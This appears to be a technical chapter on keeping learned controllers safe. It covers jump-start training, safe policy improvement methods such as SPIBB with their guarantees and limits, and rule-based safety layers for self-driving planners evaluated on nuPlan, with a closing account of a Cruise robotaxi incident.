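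### Using the controller only to start training

Engineers can also use the controller to speed up training and then discard it. In imitation, for example, a network first learns to copy the controller's actions and then improves through reinforcement learning. The network starts with reasonable behaviour, but updates guided by an untrained critic can soon ruin it. Uchendu and colleagues note that a critic needs examples of both good and bad actions, while a competent controller supplies mostly good ones.

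Their own method, jump-start reinforcement learning, lets an existing *guide policy* act first in each run. The guide can be a hand-written controller or a learned policy. Training proceeds as follows:

1. At first, the guide acts for almost the whole run, and the new policy takes over only for the last few steps.
2. The new policy learns from these final steps.
3. When the average performance of the two together reaches a set threshold, the guide hands over a little earlier.
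4. This continues until the new policy controls the whole run.

This speeds up learning because the new policy finds the reward more often. For example, a task might require 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and give a reward only at the end. Random choices would succeed about once in a million runs. If the guide makes the first 19 choices correctly, the new policy finds the reward in half of its runs. Once it has learned the last choice, it can practise the last two, and so on.

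Uchendu and colleagues prove that the number of samples required by simple random exploration can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With a suitable guide, it grows only polynomially. The guide can choose imperfect actions, provided it reaches the states on the best policy's path often enough. A guide that stands still in a maze can make learning slower than random exploration.

In their simulated grasping experiments, the guide was a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. With only 20 demonstrations, the guide grasped an object in 19% of attempts. An established learning algorithm given the same demonstrations never succeeded alone, but it reached 91% when the guide acted first. With 20,000 demonstrations, the guide, the algorithm and the combination all succeeded in 92% to 95% of attempts, so adding the guide made little difference. In a simulated door-opening task with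 a full set of recorded data, however, jump-starting lowered another algorithm's average score from about 50 to 29.

Adding a learned correction to the controller's output can work much better than using the controller only for exploration. Silver and colleagues tested a version in which the controller chose some of the actions during training but was not part of the final policy. On the hook task with noisy sensors, this version had barely begun to succeed after five million steps, while the residual version quickly reached about 80% success.

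Jump-starting guarantees no minimum performance, because the controller's share of the run shrinks to zero, after which nothing limits how far the new policy's actions can differ from the controller's. The threshold in step 3 applies only to average performance in the runs tested. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, jump-started policies outperformed the original policy in only about half of cases, and they lost its smooth motion even when they succeeded more often.

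Imitation has the same weakness. A network trained to copy a braking rule may at first brake correctly for a rare obstacle. If that obstacle never appears in later training, no reward preserves the response, and updates for ordinary driving can alter it because the same weights produce both behaviors. To keep performance from falling below the controller's, engineers have to retain the controller as a fallback or let the policy change only where recorded data support the change.

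## Changing the old policy only where data support it

Suppose a company has years of records from a cooling plant run by hand-written rules. A learning algorithm could search the records for a better policy, but the company does not want to experiment on a working plant to find out whether the new policy really is better. *Safe policy improvement* limits how much worse than the existing policy the new one can turn out to be. The existing policy is the *baseline policy*, π_b. If ρ(π) is the average return of a policy π, the algorithm has to produce, from the records alone, a policy that satisfies

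ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ζ is the permitted loss and δ is the permitted risk of exceeding it. If the baseline earns 30 on average, ζ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the new policy earns at least 28 on average with a probability of at least 95%.

The remaining 5% refers to the data, not to individual runs. Up to one dataset in 20 is so misleading that the new policy's average falls below 28 and stays there for as long as the company uses the policy. All the checking happens before deployment, so no monitor corrects the problem later.

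### Estimating a new policy's return from old records

An earlier approach is to estimate what a candidate policy would earn and reject it if the estimate is too low. Because the baseline chose the recorded actions, the estimate has to reweight them. If the baseline turns right with probability 0.2 and the candidate with probability 0.8, each recorded right turn counts four times. For a run with several decisions, the weight is the product of these ratios:

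w = Π π(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

Importance sampling averages w times the return over all recorded runs, which gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses this method to compute a lower confidence bound on the return. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same researchers, the user chooses a minimum return and a risk δ. The probability that the algorithm outputs a policy whose return is below the minimum is at most δ.

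*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the usual decision rule, which is to develop candidate policies on one part of the data, evaluate them on the rest, and pick the one with the highest lower bound on its value. If no bound exceeds the existing policy's value, the existing policy is kept. *SNPL* (2025) applies a similar rule to problems with several goals and returns the baseline policy if no candidate passes on all of them.

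Importance sampling works badly for long runs. Suppose the policies above make ten left-or-right decisions in a row. The candidate would turn right all ten times in 11% of its runs. The baseline does so about once in ten million runs, and that run would have a weight of about a million. The estimate is therefore usually too low and occasionally far too high. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the estimate's variance can be unbounded for endless runs.

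A strict confidence bound has to allow for such rare, heavily weighted runs, so it is very cautious. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) also describes a bound from Student's t-test, but it assumes that the estimate is normally distributed.

Repeated updates increase the risk. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that the probability of an error over k updates was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*. With δ = 0.05, ten updates carry a risk of up to 50%, and at 20 updates the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the risk.

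The approach works better when each run contains a single decision. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a common way of improving a language model's answers. The model generates N answers to a prompt, and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. If N is too large, the program increasingly picks answers that score highly because of its own errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average score kept rising with N while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

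Companies that rent a model often cannot see how likely it was to give a particular answer, which importance sampling normally requires. Schweisthal and colleagues show that an answer's rank is enough when the new policy samples N answers from the model and keeps the highest-scoring one. If an answer scores higher than a share F of the model's answers and there are no ties, its weight is N·F^(N−1). For N = 4, an answer that beats 90% of the others has a weight of 2.9, and one that beats half of them has a weight of 0.5. The algorithm chooses the N with the highest lower bound on the improvement. If no bound is above zero, it sets N to 1, which leaves the original model unchanged. With enough data, this rule has a high probability of not making the model worse.

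### SPIBB: deciding action by action

Rejecting a whole candidate because of a few doubtful choices wastes its good ones. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, introduced a method, SPIBB, that keeps the baseline's behaviour only where data are scarce:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state.
2. Build a model of the environment in which the probability of each outcome is its share of the records.
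3. If an action has no more than N records in a state, copy the baseline's probability of choosing it there.
4. Give the rest of the probability in that state to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated return.
5. Recalculate the estimated returns under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

In this example, one state has three actions and the threshold is N = 10. The last two columns show the probabilities that SPIBB and a greedy method would assign to each action.

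| Action | Records | Baseline probability | Estimated return | SPIBB | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.2 | 1 |

(A baseline with these probabilities would normally produce less lopsided counts. The example exaggerates the difference to make the rule clear.)

The baseline's estimated return is 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.0. C has the highest estimated return but only three records, so SPIBB keeps its probability at 0.2 and gives B the remaining 0.8. This raises the estimated return to 6.6. The greedy method always chooses C, for an estimated return of 9.

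If C's three records happened to be high and its true return is 2, the greedy policy earns 2, the baseline 4.6 and SPIBB 5.2. SPIBB's advantage over the baseline is still 0.6, because both choose C equally often and an error about C changes their returns by the same amount. But an error about B changes the difference between them. If B's true return is 4, SPIBB earns 0.6 less than the baseline, and 15 records are not enough to rule this out.

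Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but never raise it. If C's estimated return were 3 instead of 9, the variant would always choose B. Nobody has proved that the variant is safe, but it did better than the original in most of their experiments.

### How much data the proof demands

Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB's policy satisfies the definition of safe policy improvement with

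ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) √((2/N) ln(2SA·2^S/δ)) − G

V is the largest possible size of a return, γ the discount factor, S the number of states and A the number of actions. G is the improvement that the model predicts, which was 0.6 in the example. The proof has four steps:

1. Treat the poorly recorded actions as part of the environment. The new policy chooses them exactly as often as the baseline did, so the baseline's records show what happens when it does. This step requires that the baseline collected the data.
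2. Every remaining choice has more than N records. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error about the outcome of each choice is therefore at most ε, which is the square root in the formula. The term 2^S is there because an action might lead to any combination of states.
3. Errors add up over a run. With a discount factor of γ, about 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, and the estimated return of a policy is off by at most 2εV/(1 − γ).
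4. This applies to both the new policy and the baseline, so the predicted improvement is off by at most twice as much.

One of Laroche and colleagues' test problems is a grid with 25 states and four actions, where returns lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95. With N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the first term of the formula is about 181. No policy can lose more than 1, so a guarantee that the new policy loses no more than 181 is worthless. To bring this term down to 0.1, N would have to be about 33 million, so even one improvement in one state would require 33 million records of a single action there. In practice, researchers choose far lower thresholds, often between 3 and 20 and sometimes 200 or 1,000.

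Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, did a similar calculation for Wet Chicken, a standard test in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but must start again if it goes over. For a permitted loss of 8, they give a threshold of 1.8 million records of each action in each state (the formula yields 2.1 million). Their baseline earned about 30, so the guaranteed minimum would be about 22, only slightly more than the 20.7 earned by paddling at random.

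The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the method to work, but at the thresholds people normally use, it does not provide a useful lower bound on performance. The evidence for SPIBB at those thresholds comes from experiments.

### Experiments with low thresholds

Laroche and colleagues repeatedly generated a data set, trained a policy on it with each method and measured the policy's true return. They did this 100,000 times for each of their smaller problems. They looked at the average return over all policies and over the worst 1%, since a method that is usually good may occasionally produce a terrible policy.

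On the grid, the baseline earned 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The greedy method beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1% were far below the baseline, sometimes even with large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large data set contained only one or two examples of them, and the greedy method overrated those that had lucky outcomes. SPIBB's worst 1% stayed at or above the baseline, except with a low threshold and only ten recorded runs. A method based on importance sampling was nearly as safe but improved less.

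In randomly generated problems with 50 states, how much caution helped depended on how good the baseline was. When the baseline was close to the best policy, only the two SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. When it was only slightly better than random, the greedy method was also safe and improved faster, because almost any change was an improvement.

The last test was a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds, where exact states never recur. Laroche and colleagues trained a neural network and counted records of the same action in nearby states, giving closer ones more weight. The network did worse than the baseline on average without SPIBB. Adding SPIBB raised the average above the baseline's, and with a threshold of at least 8, the average of the worst 10% also exceeded it. The theorem does not cover this version, which uses a rough measure of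 similarity instead of real counts.

### When the baseline is unknown, or never varies

SPIBB requires the probability that the baseline chooses each action in each state. These probabilities are unknown when, for example, the records come from human decisions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the method to such cases by estimating the baseline from the data. The simplest estimate is the fraction of times each action was taken in each state. In the example above, this would give C a probability of 3/218, or 1.4%.

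A hand-written controller has the opposite problem. Its code is available, but it usually takes the same action whenever it is in the same state, so the records contain nothing about any other action. SPIBB would then return the controller unchanged, however many records there were. Scholl and colleagues had this problem with their hand-written rule for the boat, so they made it choose a random action 10% of the time. In a real plant, the engineers would have to allow such experiments, perhaps only within limits set by a safety filter, and accept worse performance while collecting the data.

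### A softer limit and a faulty proof

The threshold in SPIBB is abrupt. An action with ten records has to keep its old probability, while an action with eleven can take over completely. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the threshold with a budget for change in each state:

Σ e(s, a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

The sum is over all actions, ε is now the size of the budget, and e(s, a) is an error estimate that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Suppose e is 1/√n for an action with n records, and the budget is 0.1. In the example, moving probability p from A to C uses 0.65p of the budget, so the algorithm can move 0.15. C's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.35, and the estimated return rises to 6.6. SPIBB also reached 6.6, but here the whole gain depends on C's three records.

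Scholl and colleagues showed that the paper's proof of safety is invalid. The proof assumes that uncertainty cannot grow too quickly from one step to the next. For a discount factor of 0.95, it permits the error estimate to grow by a factor of less than 1.05 per step. But if a state with 100 records leads equally often to two others, each of those has only about 50 records, and its error estimate is larger by a factor of √2, or about 1.41.

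Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by requiring that, in every state, the actions the new policy chooses have led in the recorded data to average returns at least as high as the baseline's. The loss is then at most εV/(1 − γ), where V bounds the return of any single run. They tested this on the boat with a baseline return of 29.5 and a permitted loss of 8, so the guaranteed minimum was 21.5 for both versions of the repaired method. The table shows the average return of the worst 1% of policies. The guaranteed minimum for the uncertainty penalty varied and is shown in brackets.

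| Recorded steps | Repaired method | Repaired method, sharper error estimate | Uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 (26.5) |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 (29.5) |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 (37.6) |

The sharper estimate accounts for how much the recorded returns vary. The method in the last column reduces the estimated value of uncertain actions instead of limiting changes to the policy. The minimum it gives is much closer to the real result, but it depends on approximations and is not strictly proven. Even for this tiny river, with 25 positions and five actions, it took hundreds of thousands of steps to get both a useful guarantee and a clear improvement.

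### Getting more from the same data

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the amount of data that the proof of SPIBB requires without changing the algorithm. Its proof replaces each step that has many possible outcomes with a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the system move to state 1?" and, if not, "Did it move to state 2?" Estimating the answer to one such question takes fewer records than estimating a whole list of probabilities. The term 2SA·2^S in the formula becomes 8S²A², so the required number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

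The threshold falls from about 100 million to 21 million records per state-action pair for a problem with 100 states, four actions, returns of at most 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and a permitted loss of 0.1. A more exact calculation for yes-or-no questions lowers it further, but Wienhöft and colleagues still needed over 10 million, which they call infeasible in practice.

Knowledge about the system can also reduce the amount of data needed. If a robot's wheels slip with the same probability everywhere on a floor, every recorded step helps estimate that probability for the whole floor. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool such records before applying the threshold. They also discard any action whose best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst possible outcome, which requires no data. Each technique reduced the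 data required by a factor of about 100 on some of their test problems, though neither helped on all of them.

Pooling also spreads mistakes, because an unlucky estimate of the slipping probability applies to the whole floor. In some tests, the worst policies were worse with pooling than without. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced this effect. The losses stayed within the guaranteed limit, but that limit was still loose. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, the permitted loss was about 41 with the lower threshold and 19 with the higher one.

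### What a floor on average return leaves open

Suppose a baseline earns 100 in every run. A new policy that earns 111 in 99% of runs and loses 900 in a crash in the other 1% has an average return of 100.9, so it counts as a safe improvement even if no drop in average return is allowed. Unlike a Simplex monitor, safe policy improvement does not exclude any state. Designers can increase the penalty for a crash, but this also increases V, and the number of records required grows with the square of V.

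Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combine SPIBB with a shield computed from the same records. For each action, the shield assumes the worst outcome probabilities that are still compatible with the data. For an outcome with probability p̂ in n records, the margin of error is

√(ln(2/δ′) / 2n)

where δ′ is the permitted risk of error for that one estimate. Suppose an action led to a hole in the ice in 5% of records, and δ′ is 0.001. With 100 records, the margin is 19.5 percentage points, so the shield assumes a risk of 24.5% and blocks the action if the limit is 20%. With 1,000 records, the assumed risk is 11.2%, and the shield allows the action if there is little danger afterwards. The baseline has to obey the shield too, so SPIBB no longer falls back on the baseline's dangerous actions.

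Galesloot and colleagues ran each of four tests 1,000 times. With small data sets, the shielded versions had higher average returns and better results in the worst 1% of runs. In a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. In a frozen-lake test with very few records, neither kind of policy reached the goal, but the shielded ones avoided the holes while the unshielded ones fell in. With large data sets, the shield did not reduce returns.

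The designers have to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The limit also applies to each state separately, so the total risk of a run can exceed it, as with the step-by-step shields described earlier.

An average over many people can hide harm to some of them. A new treatment policy might help most patients but injure a few whom the old one would have left unharmed. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate relative to a reference policy, so that designers can look for a policy that both lowers this rate and has a good average outcome.

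The guaranteed minimum performance is also only as good as the baseline's. If a hand-written rule for a car crashes once in every thousand trips, a learned policy that crashes equally often still meets the guarantee. The tests on random problems suggest that giving up this protection may be better when the baseline is poor, but only where a failed attempt does little harm.

Finally, the guarantee covers only how the two policies compare in the environment that produced the records. Suppose the rules for a cooling plant keep some chilled water in reserve for heatwaves, and the records cover three mild summers. In thousands of recorded examples, keeping the reserve took energy and the water was never used, so SPIBB has ample data to remove the reserve. If the next summer is much hotter, SPIBB will follow the old rules in the unfamiliar heat, but those rules were designed for a plant with a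 reserve, which SPIBB will have removed.

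## Rule-based safety layers in self-driving cars

Nobody can reliably predict what every driver, cyclist and pedestrian in a city will do, so a self-driving car's safety layer cannot be proven safe in the way that a car braking towards a stationary obstacle can. Engineers have to measure how well it works. Most of these measurements concern the *planner*, the part of the software that decides where to drive and how fast. It receives the positions of other road users from the perception software and outputs a *trajectory*, a sequence of positions and speeds for the next few seconds.

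### SafetyNet: hand-written checks on a learned planner

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, made the clearest early measurement. They trained a neural network to imitate 300 hours of human driving and added a rule-based fallback layer, which works as follows:

1. The network outputs a trajectory.
2. The layer checks whether the car could follow it within set limits on acceleration, steering and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).
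3. It checks whether the trajectory would break a traffic rule, by running a red light or a stop sign, failing to give way or leaving the drivable surface.
4. It compares each planned position with the predicted positions of other road users, and rejects the trajectory if the car would hit them or come too close.
5. If the trajectory passes every check, the car follows it. If not, the layer generates alternatives that keep to the lane. Some hold a speed, some keep a distance from the vehicle in front, and some are emergency stops.
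6. The layer runs the same checks on the alternatives. Of those that pass, it picks the one closest to the network's trajectory.

The last step chooses the alternative trajectory τⁱ with the smallest distance ‖τ̄ − τⁱ‖ from the network's trajectory τ̄. For example, if the network's trajectory passes a bus at 10 m/s and would bring the car too close, slowing to 7 m/s might be enough. The layer would then choose that over a full stop.

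This keeps more of the learned policy's plan than Simplex does, but the checks cover only the planned trajectory and the predicted traffic. They do not establish that a safe alternative will still exist if the prediction is wrong.

### What the layer prevented and what it missed

Vitelli and colleagues tested the system on a separate 80 hours of recorded driving from Palo Alto and San Francisco, cut into 25-second scenes. The simulated car drove freely. Other road users kept to their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid hitting it. The table shows events per 1,000 miles.

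| Event | Network alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A collision here means coming within 5 centimetres of a road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road. A close call means coming within 25 centimetres of another road user, being less than 1.5 seconds from a collision, or following less than a second behind. The car counts as passive when it is behind the human driver's recorded position and more than 5 m/s slower.

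The network alone had a collision about every 11 miles. With the rule-based layer, the car had one every 217 miles, which is still so often that these figures are more useful for comparing the two versions than for predicting crashes on real roads. Some of the network's mistakes were systematic: it cut corners too closely and seemed to drive as though all vehicles were about the same size, which is dangerous next to a bus. Vitelli and colleagues did not test a purely rule-based planner, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network improved on one.

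SafetyNet also describes a case in which its rule-based layer failed. The network had brought the car close to the line that separates it from oncoming traffic, and the layer allowed this because no check limited how close the car could get to that line. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it. Each trajectory had looked acceptable when the layer checked it, but by the time the fallback had to act, too little room was left. SafetyNet has no recoverable set to rule out such states.

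Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. The fallback controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time. This measures how often the checks rejected the network's plans, but not how many crashes they prevented, since nobody drove the same routes without the layer. The distance is also too short to measure a crash rate, because even at the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, 150 miles would produce fewer than one collision on average.

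### When rules beat learning

The nuPlan benchmark allows a comparison of rules alone, learning alone and the two together, which SafetyNet lacks. It consists of 1,300 hours of recorded driving and a simulator that turns parts of the recordings into 15-second scenarios. A planner gets up to 100 points per scenario for progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and staying well clear of collisions. Causing a collision usually reduces the score to zero. The other vehicles respond to the planner's car in the *reactive* version and repeat their recorded movements in the *non-reactive* version.

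Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that a rule more than twenty years old beat every learned planner they tested. This rule, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), follows the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration to

a(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s\* the safety margin. The exponent δ controls how sharply the acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. With δ = 4, a car at half its target speed and with twice the required gap accelerates at 69% of the maximum. If the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the car brakes gently.

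The rule-based planner IDM scored 77 in reactive traffic, and the best learned planner scored 72. Dauner and colleagues then improved on IDM with PDM-Closed, which scored 92. PDM-Closed generates 15 trajectories by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each for four seconds, assuming that other road users keep a constant velocity, and follows the one with the best score. If that trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

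A hybrid version of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, but its learned part did not affect the driving. A third of the challenge score depended on predicting the human driver's path over eight seconds, which PDM-Closed did poorly. Dauner and colleagues therefore added a learned correction to the part of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead. This raised the prediction score from 42 to 84 without changing the driving, because the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds. When they applied the correction to the whole trajectory, the driving score in simulations where other traffic reacts to the car fell from 92 to 58.

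The benchmark also favours rule-based planners in several ways. Planners receive a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. PDM-Closed rates its trajectories with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own score. In reactive traffic, the other vehicles also use IDM, which may give an IDM planner an unfair advantage, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out.

### Do better planners still need the rules?

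Learned planners have improved greatly since then. *G2DP* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them with and without rule-based post-processing, which revises the learned trajectory before the car follows it. The table shows their scores in reactive traffic, with the newest planner last.

| Planner | Standard scenarios: alone / with rules | Hard scenarios: alone / with rules | Gain on hard scenarios |
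|---|---|---|---|
| PLUTO (2024) | 78.1 / 92.1 | 59.7 / 76.9 | 17.1 |
| Diffusion Planner (2025) | 82.8 / 92.9 | 69.2 / 82.0 | 12.8 |
| Flow Planner (2025) | 83.3 / 92.4 | 70.4 / 80.3 | 9.8 |
| G2DP (2026) | 86.7 / 92.9 | 77.6 / 81.7 | 4.1 |

PDM-Closed, which uses only rules, scores 92.1 on the standard scenarios and 75.2 on the hard ones. Combining rules with a learned component raises the score by less than one point on the standard scenarios and by up to 7 points on the hard ones.

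The benefit of adding rules shrinks as learned planners get better, but for G2DP this is partly because the planner itself includes a hand-written part. G2DP starts from a random trajectory and refines it in ten steps. In the last step, a cost function pushes the trajectory towards the planned route and away from where a second network predicts other road users will be. Yu and colleagues designed this function by hand, giving collision avoidance a weight of 0.95 and progress a weight of 0.05.

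A purely learned planner can now beat PDM-Closed on the standard scenarios. GIGAFLOW, which learned by driving against copies of itself in simulation and saw none of nuPlan's data, scored 93.8, according to Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*. Their own system scored slightly higher, at 94.2. It combines PDM-Closed with FlowDrive\*, a learned planner that already includes some post-processing. At each step, Mosaic

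1. rejects any trajectory that is predicted to cause a collision within two seconds;
2. follows the better of the remaining trajectories, according to a hand-written score;
3. brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s² if it has rejected both.

Le Large and colleagues measured the effect of each part on 1,118 scenarios:

| Configuration | Score | Collisions caused | Scenarios with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
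| PDM-Closed with the check | 92.4 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive\* with the check | 93.4 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners, no check | 92.8 | 40 | 38 |
| Both planners with the check | 94.2 | 16 | 17 |

Removing the check and the emergency stop lowered the score by only 1.4 points but raised the number of collisions from 16 to 40. An average score can therefore fail to reflect most of a safety layer's effect. A second planner didn't reduce collisions further, but it improved the driving in other ways. It also made emergency stops rarer, because one planner usually had an acceptable trajectory when the other did not. Both planners failed the check at once in only 0.12% of steps.

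Of the 16 remaining collisions, ten were unavoidable or came from faulty recordings in the benchmark, such as recordings of vehicles that did not exist. Two were the other road user's fault. The last four happened because of noisy recordings or because another road user did not keep the constant velocity that the check assumes.

### More realistic traffic and imperfect perception

Rules do less well when the surrounding traffic does not follow similar rules. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced nuPlan's rule-based IDM vehicles with learned ones that behave more like human drivers. On the hard scenarios, the score of the rule-based PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner's rose from 68.8 to 75.7 without any post-processing. The new traffic may in turn favour learned planners, since both it and Diffusion Planner imitate recorded driving. Peng and colleagues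 did not test Diffusion Planner with rules added, so the result is evidence against using rules as the main driver, but it is little evidence about using them to check a learned planner.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) argue that nuPlan's standard scenarios are too easy, because a car can do well by following its lane and avoiding collisions. They selected 1,000 scenarios with blocked lanes, merging traffic and difficult turns. When the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlled the other vehicles, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 24 and a policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.

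They then combined the two with the usual roles reversed. PDM-Closed drives by default, and the learned policy takes over when all 15 of the rule-based trajectories would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. This combination scored 57. It also beat both of its parts on 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, scoring 69 against 64 for PDM-Closed and 58 for the learned policy. But in the difficult scenarios with very cautious traffic, it scored 39 and the learned policy alone scored 40, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

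When rules handle routine driving well but get stuck in unusual situations, it can make sense to use the learned policy as the fallback. This improves average performance but doesn't guarantee safety, because the unverified policy takes over when the rules yield no safe option.

All these tests gave the planners exact information about their surroundings. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested hand-written planners on the output of a real perception system. Look replaced only the planner in UniAD, a neural network that drives from camera images, so the hand-written planners had to work with the objects that UniAD detected. In a photorealistic simulator, nine of 16 hand-written planners scored higher than UniAD's own. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100.

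The improvement was largest with stationary and oncoming cars. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, compared with 13 for the best hand-written planner. But the hand-written planner did no better when another car steered directly at the vehicle, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not include this behavior.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the hand-written planner completed the route using the same perception, so better planning would have prevented the crash. In another 131, both planners hit a car. A safety layer that uses the same perception as the learned planner may be unable to prevent many of those crashes, although Look could not determine how many were due to perception. UniAD is also an older system. WA-JEPA, a learned model from 2026, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than any of the hand-written planners.

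### What companies use on the road

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes its learned planner in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. A large model combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. A separate validation layer in the car then verifies these trajectories. These checks are possible because the model outputs explicit objects and road features as well as internal numerical representations. Waymo does not explain which rules the layer contains or what the car does when a trajectory fails verification.

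NVIDIA's system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two sets of driving software in parallel. NVIDIA describes one as an end-to-end system, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, and the other as a "classical safety stack" that provides redundancy and guardrails. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's full system also includes a "policy and safety evaluator". Unlike Waymo's taxis, the Mercedes requires a human driver to supervise it.

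Neither company's crash record isolates the effect of its safety layer. When Waymo published its description, its cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over the same distance. That figure reflects the whole system, including the sensors, the learned planner, the validation layer and Waymo's choice of where to operate. NVIDIA's cars also have a human driver as a further safeguard. Neither company has published a comparison with the layer switched off or reported how often the layer intervenes.

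A company could safely estimate the layer's effect by replaying recorded drives in simulation with and without it, as Vitelli and colleagues did. Rule-based layers also make it hard for researchers to judge the learned part alone, so *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) excludes planners that rely heavily on rule-based post-processing from its comparison.

### The case for relying on learning

Developers who favour end-to-end learning argue that hand-written rules do not scale, because engineers have to anticipate each situation, write a rule for it and adjust that rule for every new city. A learned planner, they argue, improves with more data. *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Niendorf and Agon, 2021) makes this case for the planner used in SafetyNet. An early version crossed lane boundaries and left the road when turning. After the team added more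 recordings of turns to the training data, the car stayed in its lane without anyone having to write a rule about turning.

A safety layer can also limit a good planner. SafetyNet's layer made the car passive more often, and a layer that forbids crossing a solid line might leave a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry. Checks on objects and lanes also require the system to describe the scene as objects and lanes. A network that goes directly from images to steering may react correctly to something missing from the system's list of detected objects, and a rule based only on that list might overrule it.

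GIGAFLOW's score and the shrinking benefit of post-processing support this view, but SafetyNet's results suggest a limit. As the training data grew from 5 to 300 hours, Vitelli and colleagues found that most measures of driving improved but collisions did not fall quickly. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few dangerous situations to learn from. Current systems train on far more data, and simulation can supply many dangerous situations, but rare failures remain the hardest to measure.

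Niendorf and Agon kept a light rule-based layer that guaranteed, for example, that the car would stop at least a set distance from a red light. They present this layer as a way to develop the learned planner faster, because it let the team test an imperfect planner on real roads while improving it. On this view, developers can remove a rule once the planner has improved enough that the rule causes more problems than it prevents.

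### A fallback that moved when it should have stayed still

A car's fallback is usually to stop or pull over. Mosaic's emergency stop doesn't have to pass the collision check, because no other options remain. Two incidents in San Francisco showed much about what happens after a car stops that simulations lasting 15 or 25 seconds are too short to show.

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. She was seriously injured but survived.

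Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause of the accident. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the first collision. But after hitting her, it classified the impact as a collision with the side of the taxi, for which the programmed response was to pull over to the outermost lane. If the taxi had classified the impact correctly, it would have made an emergency stop.

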